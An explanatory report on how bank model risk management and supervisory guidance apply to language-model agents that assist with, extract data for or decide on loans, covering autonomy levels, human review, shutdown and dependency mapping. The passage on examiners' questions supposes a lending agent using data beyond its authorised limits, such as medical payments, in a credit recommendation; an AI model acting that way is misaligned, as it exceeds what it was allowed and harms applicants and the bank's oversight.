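# Bank Model Risk Management Applied to Language Model Agents in Lending

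## Loan decisions, bank model risk management and language model agents

Model risk management (MRM) is a bank's set of practices for finding and limiting the harm that wrong or misused models can do. Banks developed it for statistical models, including the credit models that estimate whether a borrower will repay. They have recently begun experimenting with language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, and with agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a database search and acting on the results. In lending, an agent might read an application, look up the applicant's credit history, compare both with the bank's rules and recommend refusing the loan.

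Supervisors and risk managers are still working out how far the controls for credit models apply to language model agents. The answer depends largely on which part of the lending process the agent takes over.

### How a bank decides on a loan

A consumer or small-business loan starts with an application, which gives the applicant's income, existing debts and the amount and purpose of the loan. The bank adds its own records of the customer and buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders. It uses this information to judge the applicant's willingness and capacity to repay. Underwriting standards generally cover both, according to the credit card lending manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a federal bank supervisor (FDIC, 2024). Past payment behaviour is the main evidence of willingness. For capacity, lenders often use the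 debt-to-income ratio, which is monthly debt payments divided by monthly income.

A written lending policy tells staff what to do with this information. Fair4All Finance's *Lending Policy Credit Risk* (2024), a British guide for lenders, distinguishes between fixed rules, rules drawn from data analysis, rules that use a credit score, and rules that rely on expert judgment. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, no matter who applies it.

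In an invented example, an applicant who earns $5,200 a month asks a bank for a $20,000 loan. The applicant has debt payments of $2,236 a month, which is 43% of income, and has made two late payments in the past year. The bank's policy, also invented, refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income or who has two or more recent late payments. This applicant fails both tests, and either failure alone would be enough for refusal. At this income, the 40% limit is $2,080 a month, so the applicant is $156 over it.

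Fixed rules do not settle every application, and for the rest many lenders use a scorecard. A scorecard is a conventional statistical model that adds points for the applicant's characteristics to estimate the chance of default. The developer fits it to past loans whose outcomes the bank already knows, commonly with a method called logistic regression. The total score stands for the odds of repayment. Suppose a bank sets its scale so that 600 points mean 30 repaid loans for every default, and each further 20 points double those odds:

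score = 600 + (20 / ln 2) × ln(odds / 30)

An applicant with 620 points then has odds of 60 to 1, or about a 1.6% chance of default. At 580 points, the odds are 15 to 1 and the chance of default is about 6.3%. Choosing a cutoff on this scale is a business decision rather than a statistical one, because it depends on how much default the bank will accept.

These estimates are useful but rough. In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained a more flexible credit model, built from many small decision trees, on 1.1 million loans from the online lender Lending Club and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the model ranked the defaulter as riskier about 71% of the time, even with Lending Club's own risk grade among its inputs. With a cutoff at a 23% chance of default, it classified 65% of the loans correctly. Predicting repayment for every loan would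 have been correct 84% of the time, since fewer than 16% of the borrowers defaulted, but would have been useless to a lender. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of a credit model. Lenders care more about whether the model ranks applicants correctly by risk and whether its predicted default rates match actual ones.

Loan officers still make many lending decisions, particularly for small businesses. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024) distinguishes hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, such as a business plan that the owner explains to an officer. Soft information is hard to reduce to a number and loses value outside the setting where the officer gathered it. Jacob Goldson, who worked on the survey, said in an FDIC podcast that the team asked banks what they collect for loans from $25,000 to $3 million, including whether an officer interviews the applicant.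 Large and small banks' answers differed most for the smaller loans.

Full automation was rare. Outside credit cards, one in ten banks in the FDIC survey had a scoring system that could automate at least part of some underwriting. Fewer than one in thirty used such a system to approve loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would do so for a loan of $250,000. The FDIC collected these answers in 2022, before banks had language model agents to consider. The answers imply that, at most banks, an agent deciding small-business loans would replace work done by a loan officer rather than a scorecard.

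### How banks came to treat models as a risk

Lenders used scorecards widely long before supervisors wrote general guidance on models. In a 1997 bulletin on scorecards, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote that lenders had developed the first ones more than 50 years earlier and now used them for credit cards, instalment loans, mortgages and small-business credit. OCC examiners had found that some banks applied a scorecard to products or regions it was not developed for, without checking that it worked there. At others, staff lacked the training to monitor the scorecard, computer systems could not track its results, or officers overrode it too often (OCC, 1997). The OCC also listed scorecards with potentially discriminatory inputs, but most of the problems were in how banks used the models, not in the statistics.

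The OCC followed in 2000 with guidance on model risk that concentrated on validation, or checking whether a model performs as expected. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC issued the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve letter number. It also covered how banks develop models, who may use them and for what, and who is accountable for them. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which does not cover agents.

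SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, even an expert's opinion, as long as the output was a number. A scorecard easily fits this definition because it uses a points table to turn an applicant's details into a score, which a lender can use to make a decision.

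The guidance identified two main causes of model risk. A model may give inaccurate results because of errors in its theory, data or computer code. A sound model may also fail because it is misused, for instance in a new market that differs from the one in its data. The examiners' complaints of 1997 were mostly about such misuse. Both causes can cost the bank money, and SR 11-7 told banks to manage model risk like any other risk, by identifying its sources and size.

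SR 11-7 described validation in more detail than the other remedies and divided it into three parts. The first is evaluating conceptual soundness. The validator examines why the developer chose these characteristics, what assumptions the model relies on, and whether the past loans resemble the applicants the bank now expects. The validator also runs new tests, such as a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing one input slightly to see how the output changes. If a $10 change in monthly income moved an applicant's score by 40 points, the scorecard would probably be unstable.

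Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If a scorecard gives a group of borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 5% of them should default. Back-testing makes this comparison on a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Borrowers can take years to default, so for models that forecast far ahead, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for early-warning measures that start soon after launch, in addition to back-testing.

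Ongoing monitoring lasts as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the incoming data remain accurate, that only approved people can alter the code, and that the model still suits the bank's customers and products. They compare its results with a benchmark, such as a model from an outside vendor. They also study overrides, cases where an officer sets the model's output aside. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often means the model needs revision. The guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate it again after any material change.

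Validation helps little if the validator cannot get anything changed. SR 11-7 therefore made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Developers are poor judges of their own work, and the business staff who use a model tend not to question results that favour them. As a practical sign that challenge is working, the guidance suggested a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of what validators found.

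Challenge in turn depends on documentation, which had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, what it assumes and where it fails. This is manageable for a scorecard because the points table shows almost completely how the model reaches a score.

Writing as a model risk manager at Citigroup, Sharma (2026) argued in *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI* that the guidance rested on unstated assumptions that a model has a bounded scope, that its parameters do not change between reviews, and that someone can later reconstruct how it reached a result. The text of SR 11-7 partly supports this, since its rules on code changes and revalidation work only if the bank knows when its model has changed. Sharma still regarded the principles of governance, independent validation and effective challenge as sound, and wanted supervisors to revise the framework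 rather than abandon it.

### What an agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text one word or word fragment at a time, usually choosing each with some randomness. It becomes an agent when software lets its output trigger actions and feeds the results back to it. A run for the invented applicant might go as follows.

1. The software supplies the language model with instructions, the application and a list of available tools.
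2. The model writes a request for the credit bureau report. The software fetches the report and adds it to the text in front of the model.
3. The report contains two late payments in the past year. The model next requests the bank's lending policy, and the software retrieves the relevant passage.
4. The model requests a calculation, $2,236 divided by $5,200, and gets back 43%.
5. The model writes its decision. It refuses the loan and states 92% confidence.
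6. The software sends the decision to an officer or directly to the bank's loan system.

The 92% is a number the language model wrote about the correctness of its own answer, not a chance of default like a scorecard's output. Its usefulness depends on calibration, meaning whether answers given at 92% confidence are right 92% of the time.

The word "workflow" covers the whole system, which includes the language model, the instructions, the retrieved documents, the tools, the fixed rules and any human steps. All of these affect the result, so a change to the policy document in step 3 could turn a refusal into an approval even if the language model stayed the same.

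*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes four ways agents differ from the models around which MRM developed. Randomness enters at every step, so two runs on the same file can follow different paths. The agent selects its tools while it works, so its developers cannot list the sequence of calls in advance. It may hand part of the task to another agent, whose faults can then affect its own results. Finally, an outside company usually controls the underlying language model and can update it on its own schedule. The first two points apply less strongly in lending if a bank scripts the order of the steps and leaves the language model only the reading and writing. Scripting removes much of the variation in path, but also some of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive. The last point applies to any bank that rents its language model, however simple the workflow.

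### Three roles in lending

An agent in the assistant role summarises a file for a loan officer, who makes the decision. For the invented applicant, it might write a page reporting the 43% ratio and the two late payments. The agent's mistakes affect the applicant only by changing what the officer believes. If the summary left out a late payment, the officer would catch the omission only by checking the bureau report.

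An agent in the extractor role reads pay slips and bank statements and fills in the income and debt fields for a conventional credit model, whose fixed rules and scorecard make the decision. If the agent mistook a one-off payment for salary and recorded a monthly income of $5,600 instead of $5,200, the applicant's ratio would drop to 39.9%, just inside the limit, and one of the two grounds for refusal would disappear. A validator who tested only the scorecard would miss this error, because the conventional model may work correctly and still give the wrong result from wrong inputs.

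In the decider role, the agent recommends or makes the loan decision, as in the invented case. Its reading of the file and its application of the policy both directly affect the applicant, and if the loan is refused, the lender must by law tell the applicant the main reasons.

Agents that decide loans can differ greatly in how closely people watch them. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a five-level scale of autonomy. At the first level, a person approves every action. At the second, a person can intervene, but the action goes ahead after a set time if nobody does. At the third, a person reviews the day's logs. At the fourth, a person sees only exceptions, and at the fifth, nobody reviews individual actions. An agent that refuses the invented applicant could be at any of these levels. If it misread a pay slip, an officer at the first level would have the chance to notice before the refusal went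 out, but at the third level the applicant might already have the bank's answer by the time anyone reviewed the logs.

### Which roles lenders use

The strongest evidence of deployment comes from a supervisor. In December 2025 the OCC reported that some banks were deploying sophisticated AI models to improve credit underwriting, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). The OCC examines these banks, so its report is stronger evidence than a vendor's announcement would be. But its description is unspecific and fits a machine-learning credit model like Tiwari's at least as well as it fits an agent.

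Claims specifically about agents are more recent and less detailed. Sharma wrote in February 2026 that financial institutions were beginning to deploy agents that can make autonomous decisions, but named no institution and described no lending use. In November 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. Its opening summary lists credit decisioning first among the business activities in which banks may use these systems. This suggests that the OCC expects examiners to encounter such use, but the summary does not give the number of banks involved or distinguish agents that make credit decisions from those that prepare files.

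The assistant role has the most concrete description. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of typical bank uses, one of which is chatbots that retrieve and summarise outside research for credit memos, the documents in which bank staff set out the case for a loan. Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues write as employees of Wells Fargo, but not on the bank's behalf. A table of typical uses is weaker evidence than a statement that a particular bank runs such a system.

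Some published systems are research prototypes, so we can learn about design from them but not about use. Tiwari's CredWise combines the credit model described earlier with a policy search, a database tool and an agent layer that routes each question to a component. A human reviewer makes the final decision. The agent layer routed 43 of 45 prepared cases correctly. Tiwari tested the complete workflow on only one applicant, which shows that the parts connect but not how often the combined output would mislead a reviewer.

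None of these sources identifies a lender whose agent approves or refuses applicants, or describes an extractor in use at a named bank. Such systems may well exist, since a bank can run one without publishing anything about it.

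## Which supervisory rules cover agents in lending

The main US federal guidance on bank models, SR 26-2, does not cover an agent that works on loan files. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it together on April 17, 2026, and excluded agents in a footnote. The agencies still expect banks to control their agents, and examiners already ask about them. The guidance usually still covers a scorecard that works alongside the agent, so coverage differs from one role to another.

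### What SR 26-2 covers

In SR 26-2, the agencies kept SR 11-7's requirement that a model produce quantitative estimates but narrowed the rest of the definition. They added the word "complex" and removed mathematical theories from those a model may apply, leaving statistical, economic and financial theories. The Federal Reserve's text also excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and software that follows fixed rules not based on any of these three kinds of theory.

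In the invented case from the previous section, calculating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is simple arithmetic. The 40% limit is a fixed rule, and whether it falls within the definition depends on how the bank chose the number. If a credit committee chose 40% because other lenders use it, the limit is outside the definition. If analysts chose it by comparing default rates at different debt levels, it arguably rests on statistical theory and is harder to classify.

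A scorecard fitted by logistic regression almost certainly remains a model, because the agencies state that their principles apply to traditional statistical models. The slight doubt arises because a points table is easy to read and the agencies do not explain how complex a method has to be to count as a model. The principles also apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, which would include a credit model built from decision trees. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew the agency's 1997 scorecard guidance for national banks and the model risk management booklet in its examiners' handbook.

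The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally exclude smaller banks, reasoning that these typically have internal practices suited to their size. But a smaller bank may still be covered if it relies on many or complex models, or if its activities go beyond traditional community banking. For example, the guidance could plausibly cover a $4 billion bank that lends nationwide over the internet using several machine-learning models, but probably not a bank of the same size whose officers decide small-business loans in person.

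The threshold responds to complaints about SR 11-7. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that industry feedback and OCC comments indicated supervisors and banks were applying SR 11-7 more prescriptively than its drafters had intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate their models every year.

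SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism (usually an examiner's finding that the bank has to fix something) for failing to comply with it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

Suppose a bank has not validated its scorecard for four years. An examiner cannot criticise the bank merely for departing from SR 26-2. But if the scorecard became inaccurate in that time and the bank made many bad loans because of it, the examiner could criticise the practice as unsafe and cite the missed validation as evidence. The bank's main incentives to validate are now the risk of that criticism and its own interest in avoiding losses.

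### The footnote on agents

Footnote 3 of the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool, process or system the guidance does not cover. So the agencies expect a bank to have controls for its agents, but they do not specify any.

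Even without the footnote, an agent would fit the definition of a model poorly. A recommendation to refuse a loan is not a quantitative estimate. The 92% confidence in the invented case is a number, but the agent did not get it by applying a statistical theory to the applicant's data. An agent asked for a probability of default would come closer to meeting the definition, but the footnote would still exclude it.

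The footnote defines neither "generative" nor "agentic", so it is unclear whether it applies to some systems. For example, a bank might use a language model only to sort incoming files into pay slips and bank statements. The technology is generative, but its output is a label from a short fixed list, as with an ordinary classifier, so a bank could reasonably conclude either that the footnote applies or that it doesn't.

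At a bank large enough for SR 26-2 to be relevant, the definition and the footnote together apply to the three lending roles as follows.

| Role | The agent | The rest of the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Outside SR 26-2 | The officer's judgment is not a model. A scorecard the officer consults is inside. |
| Extractor | Outside SR 26-2 | The scorecard is inside. The debt-to-income calculation and most fixed limits are outside. |
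| Decider | Outside SR 26-2 | A scorecard the agent calls as a tool is inside. The agent's decision is outside. |

The extractor role is the most awkward because the guidance doesn't cover the agent but does cover the model that uses its output. The agencies treat input quality as part of a model's inherent risk, and model testing under SR 26-2 may include a critical assessment of data quality. A validator reviewing the scorecard therefore has good reason to ask where its income figures come from and how often they are wrong, so the guidance indirectly applies to some of the agent's work.

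Validating the scorecard does not catch all of the agent's errors. The misread pay slip in the previous section moved the applicant just inside the 40% limit. If the bank applies that limit as a fixed rule before it scores anyone, the error passes from the agent to a calculation, both of which the supervisory rules exclude, and then to the limit, which they probably exclude too. The scorecard's validator might never see the error.

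The gap in coverage is largest when the agent makes the lending decision. A bank that replaces its scorecard with an agent moves that decision outside the guidance, although it can lose as much money on bad loans as before. If the bank keeps the scorecard as one of the agent's tools, the guidance still covers the score but not the agent's judgment about how to use it. The exclusion does not change lending law, including the duty to tell a refused applicant the principal reasons.

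### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, seven months after SR 26-2, the OCC issued an examiner framework (Bulletin 2026-54) for the systems that SR 26-2 had left out in its footnote. Following a recent executive order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, so a system does not have to outperform people to count as SI. The OCC notes that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the principles of SR 26-2 already apply to other SI systems.

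The framework creates no new expectations for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework may still influence banks in practice. Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it is not binding. Knowing what examiners may ask also gives banks a reason to prepare answers.

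The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency it gives the system and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. In lending, a simple agent that refuses applicants without review would rank as riskier than a far more capable one that summarises files for an officer.

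Examiners are not to treat SI as a separate risk category. An agent that approves too many weak borrowers adds to credit risk, and one that gives applicants the wrong reasons for refusal adds to compliance risk. The bank should manage both risks through the framework it already has for them.

The OCC sorts sixteen components under six pillars. Two of the components, human controls and cybersecurity, each appear under two pillars.

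| Pillar | What it addresses | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | Consequences if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification and criticality assessment |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls; MRM; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
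| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | Evidence that controls keep working | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes many of these components in more detail. For the permitted-use component, a bank may write down what the agent is and is not designed to do, who can start it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend the agent. The invented lender's document might let the agent read bureau reports and the lending policy and recommend a refusal, but not send one.

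The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves each output before anyone acts on it and a person who monitors the system and can intervene. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average results. An agent that is right in 98% of cases could still merit attention if its errors fell on one kind of applicant. For consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would suspend the system and operate without it. A lender whose agent decides applications would need enough loan officers, or a working scorecard, to handle them while the agent was off.

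Model risk management (MRM) is one of the framework's sixteen components, even though SR 26-2 excludes the systems the framework mainly covers. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC holds that certain MRM principles "may be instructive" for developing, using, validating, governing and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of the use, the rate of change, the randomness of the outputs and the bank's reliance on outside or continuously updated models.

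This is much weaker than extending SR 26-2 to agents would be, but it gives an OCC examiner who asks how a bank validated its agent a document to cite. The framework also has no $30 billion threshold. Examiners may use it at community banks if they tailor the work to the bank's size, complexity and risk profile, so a small national bank's agent could receive attention that its scorecard does not.

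### What examiners asked in 2026

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for the framework. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that both the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI a standing topic in routine examinations by June 2026. It draws on a Reuters report that cites three people with knowledge of the matter. Lending was one of the higher-risk functions examiners asked about. The agencies were mainly gathering facts and did not order particular practices.

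Many of the questions were about how to control a system that goes wrong. Examiners asked what technical limits the bank had set, how people review the output, whether the bank could shut the system down, and which staff had authority to step in. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met standards comparable to the bank's, and how the bank would detach itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) adds that examiners were concerned about systems that access or infer data beyond their authorised limits. A lending agent with broad access to customer records might, for example, factor medical payments from a bank statement into a credit recommendation, although nobody had approved that use.

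By October, regulators' questions had turned further towards agents. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

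These reports contain little about whether an agent's loan decisions are correct. An emergency shutdown stops the agent from refusing more applicants, but it does not show whether the agent's earlier refusals were right. The reports are second-hand and probably incomplete, so examiners may well ask about accuracy too. Their questions would come from MRM, and Tolomia reports that examiners were already extending their existing tools, including model risk guidance, to assess AI.

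In April the OCC announced that the three agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. Such requests invite public comment and often precede new guidance. According to Tolomia, the agencies had not yet issued the request as of early July, and there is no clear public sign that they have since. The OCC's framework does not replace the request, because the OCC alone wrote it and it is for examiners.

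### State supervisors

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). That is a share of the number of banks, not of their assets, and the very largest US banks have national charters. Either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC also supervises each state-chartered bank, but the OCC's framework does not apply to these banks.

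On September 16, 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state agencies' umbrella group, published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, the group describes the guide as a resource for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial institutions.

An online lender without a bank charter falls outside both SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework, but it may be more willing than a bank to let an agent decide loans. A state examiner could use the new guide to question that lender about its agent. As with the OCC's framework, examiners "may" use the guide, so practice could differ from state to state.

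### Rules in other countries

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk any AI system intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. This classification depends on the system's use, so it covers a generative agent in the decider role for consumer loans. Binding duties for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. Loans to companies fall outside this category because a company is not a natural person.

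The assistant and extractor roles are less clear under the Act. The Act exempts listed systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, provided they pose no significant risk. Copying an income figure from a pay slip looks like a narrow procedural task. However, the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and EU law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's economic situation. An assistant that summarises an applicant's repayment record and comments on its strength could well be profiling.

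Under the Act as adopted, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that firms need for compliance were late. When a European lender has to comply therefore depends on that amendment.

The United Kingdom has kept to model risk management but defines a model more broadly. Supervisory statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, took effect in May 2024. Its definition of a model includes those with qualitative outputs, so an agent's written recommendation to refuse a loan might count as model output in the UK even though it would not in the US. The statement applies only to banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models, which excludes many smaller lenders.

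Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions. It defines a model to include AI and machine-learning methods that process input data to generate results. The results need not be numbers, so the definition seems to cover both an agent that extracts an income figure from a pay slip and one that reviews a loan file and refuses the application.

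In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for AI risk management that would apply to all financial institutions, in proportion to their size and use of AI, and would expressly cover generative AI and agents. Unlike the EU's statute, these would be supervisory guidelines.

An international bank with a single lending agent could therefore face legal duties in Europe, model risk management expectations in Britain and Canada, and no specific guidance for banks from federal supervisors in the United States. Many such banks would find it simpler to build one set of controls that meets the strictest standard than to run a different set in each country. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are also pressing banks to improve their recovery plans in case AI seriously disrupts financial markets.

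### Whether the exclusion should stand

Two months before SR 26-2, Sharma, the Citigroup model risk manager, supported extending MRM to agents by revising the framework rather than abandoning it. This was not a reply to the footnote, but it applies directly. One reason to extend MRM is that large banks already employ validators with the standing to get a model changed. Another is that when an agent extracts income for a scorecard, its errors can distort the score, so one team should be able to trace them from end to end. Extension would also remove any incentive to replace a scorecard with an agent to avoid scrutiny.

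Others think existing tools can handle AI but don't endorse MRM in particular. Six months before SR 26-2, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, argued that the federal framework was well positioned to accommodate AI, but that banks and examiners needed a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect. The footnote did little to clarify those expectations for agents. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued that examiners already have some tools to make sure these systems operate safely. He was responding to federal guidance that stopped short of rules.

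Extending SR 26-2 to agents would give supervisors almost no new power, because it is not enforceable even for scorecards. It would, however, give validators a clear mandate to examine agents and a shared vocabulary for doing so. The complaints about SR 11-7 at community banks also suggest that general principles can become rigid routines that small banks struggle to afford.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which have excluded agentic AI. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. That proposal concerns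 the strength of supervision generally and would not create a rule about agents.

The best argument for separate rules comes from SR 26-2's definition of model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. When a bank wrongly refuses a good borrower, it loses some interest income, but the applicant may lose a car or a business. Controls designed around the bank's losses will tend to undervalue the harm to the applicant, and they would do the same if applied to agents. A statute could protect the applicant directly, as the EU's does. The EU's experience also shows the drawback of this approach, since the Commission proposed delaying the duties for credit scoring before they had begun.

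In February 2026 the US Treasury Department issued the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that is one of six planned resources on AI, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026). It has 230 control objectives, and more than 100 financial institutions helped develop it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expects state regulators to look to guidance of this kind for emerging best practice (*Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). If they do, the voluntary framework could gain some of the influence that SR 11-7 once had, without Congress acting.

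In footnote 3, the three agencies took the third position, leaving the choice of controls to banks, because of the speed of change. Guidance written for the agents of early 2026 might have specified tests that were obsolete by the end of the year, and banks might have kept running them because examiners expected it. Banks also know their own uses better than rule-writers do, and many of those uses are harmless. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses.

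Banks remain responsible even with this kind of discretion. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, acknowledges that regulators see definitive guidance as impractical at the current pace of change, but argues that banks must address the risks anyway. In a May speech quoted by Tolomia, Bowman said that banks were relying on existing risk frameworks for AI and that "we should assess whether our supervisory guidance is fit for the future".

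Footnote 3 is a problem for lending because it determines coverage by technology, while the OCC's framework lets banks classify uses by their consequences. Judged by consequences, an assistant that drafts a credit memo needs less control than a scorecard that refuses applicants, and an agent that refuses applicants needs at least as much as the scorecard. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard but neither the assistant nor the agent. The argument for lighter requirements is therefore persuasive for the assistant, weaker for an extractor whose figures determine the outcome, and very weak for the agent that refuses applicants.

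## Deciding what counts as the model: inventory, risk tier, vendors and changes

Validation results apply to the specific model that was tested. If a bank validates a scorecard in March and wants to rely on the findings in September, it can compare the points tables from the two dates to confirm that nothing has changed. Narayanan and Nagaraj, like Sharma, argue that model risk management depends on models staying the same until someone deliberately changes them.

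An agent workflow can change without anyone at the bank deciding to change the model, for instance when the provider updates the model or a compliance officer uploads a revised lending policy. The bank therefore has to decide what it is validating, and which changes would make the results out of date, before it designs any tests.

### Registering the parts or the whole

The invented lender's workflow has at least seven parts that can change separately.

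| Part | Who usually changes it | How a fault could affect the invented applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Language model version | The provider | The agent misreads a pay slip |
| Instructions | The bank's developers | The agent treats two late payments as a warning instead of grounds for refusal |
| Policy text | Credit policy staff | The text gives a debt limit of 45% instead of 40% |
| Retrieval index, which finds the relevant policy passage | IT staff or a vendor | The agent receives last year's limit |
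| Tools | The bank or the credit bureau | The bureau report arrives without the late payments |
| Scorecard | The bank's modellers | The score understates the chance of default |
| Routing rules | Lending operations staff | A refusal goes out without an officer's review |

Registering each part separately gives each one an owner who understands it. SR 26-2 covers the scorecard, so it needs an entry anyway. If ten workflows share a language model, the bank can record a fault in the model once and see which workflows it affects.

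But most of the parts can't be tested for accuracy on loans by themselves. A language model cannot be right or wrong about the invented applicant until it has instructions and a policy to apply. Parts that pass their own tests can also fail in combination. For example, if the agent correctly reports income before tax but the policy's 40% limit is meant for income after tax, the resulting ratio will be wrong even though neither part has a fault.

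If the bank registers only the whole workflow, it tests what applicants receive. But a single entry doesn't show which parts are shared, and every edit creates a new workflow. Two versions of each of the seven parts make 128 possible workflows, and testing one gives only indirect evidence about the other 127.

The best solution is probably to validate the workflow as a whole and link its inventory entry to a versioned entry for each part. Each validation result would then apply to one listed combination of versions. US supervisors allow this approach. The Federal Reserve calls model inventories common industry practice and says an effective one has enough information for a bank to understand its model risks individually and in aggregate. Under the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, an inventory may link an agent's permitted uses to its owner, provenance, autonomy, and the plans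 for monitoring it and for operating without it.

### How an income error spreads

SR 26-2 treats assessing aggregate risk as sound practice. Aggregate risk comes from dependencies among models, or from shared data, assumptions or methods that could make several models fail at once. A lending workflow has such a dependency wherever one part uses a figure that another part produced.

Overstating the invented applicant's income by 7.5% is enough to bring the debt ratio within the 40% limit, so debt is no longer a reason for refusal. The bank would still refuse the applicant because of the two late payments, but it would give an incomplete list of reasons. If the applicant had no late payments, the error would turn a refusal into an approval.

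The same 7.5% error would make no difference to someone whose true ratio was 30%, because the ratio would only fall to about 28%. The bank therefore can't tell from an extraction accuracy rate how many decisions are wrong. That number depends on how many applicants are close to a limit, and the bank can find it only by running the errors through the rest of the workflow.

If the scorecard also uses income, the overstated figure probably raises the applicant's score too. A single misread pay slip then weakens both the debt limit and the scorecard, which a bank might regard as separate safeguards.

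Sharma points out that reliance on a few AI vendors can also create correlated risks across institutions and make each firm's own controls less effective. For example, if several lenders use the same language model and it misreads a common type of pay slip, they could wrongly refuse the same applicant.

### A proposal to map dependencies

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose keeping the inventory as a graph. Each agent is a node, and an arrow runs from each agent to any agent that uses its output. The inventory also controls which agents may run. If an agent fails its behavioural test, the software blocks every agent downstream of it.

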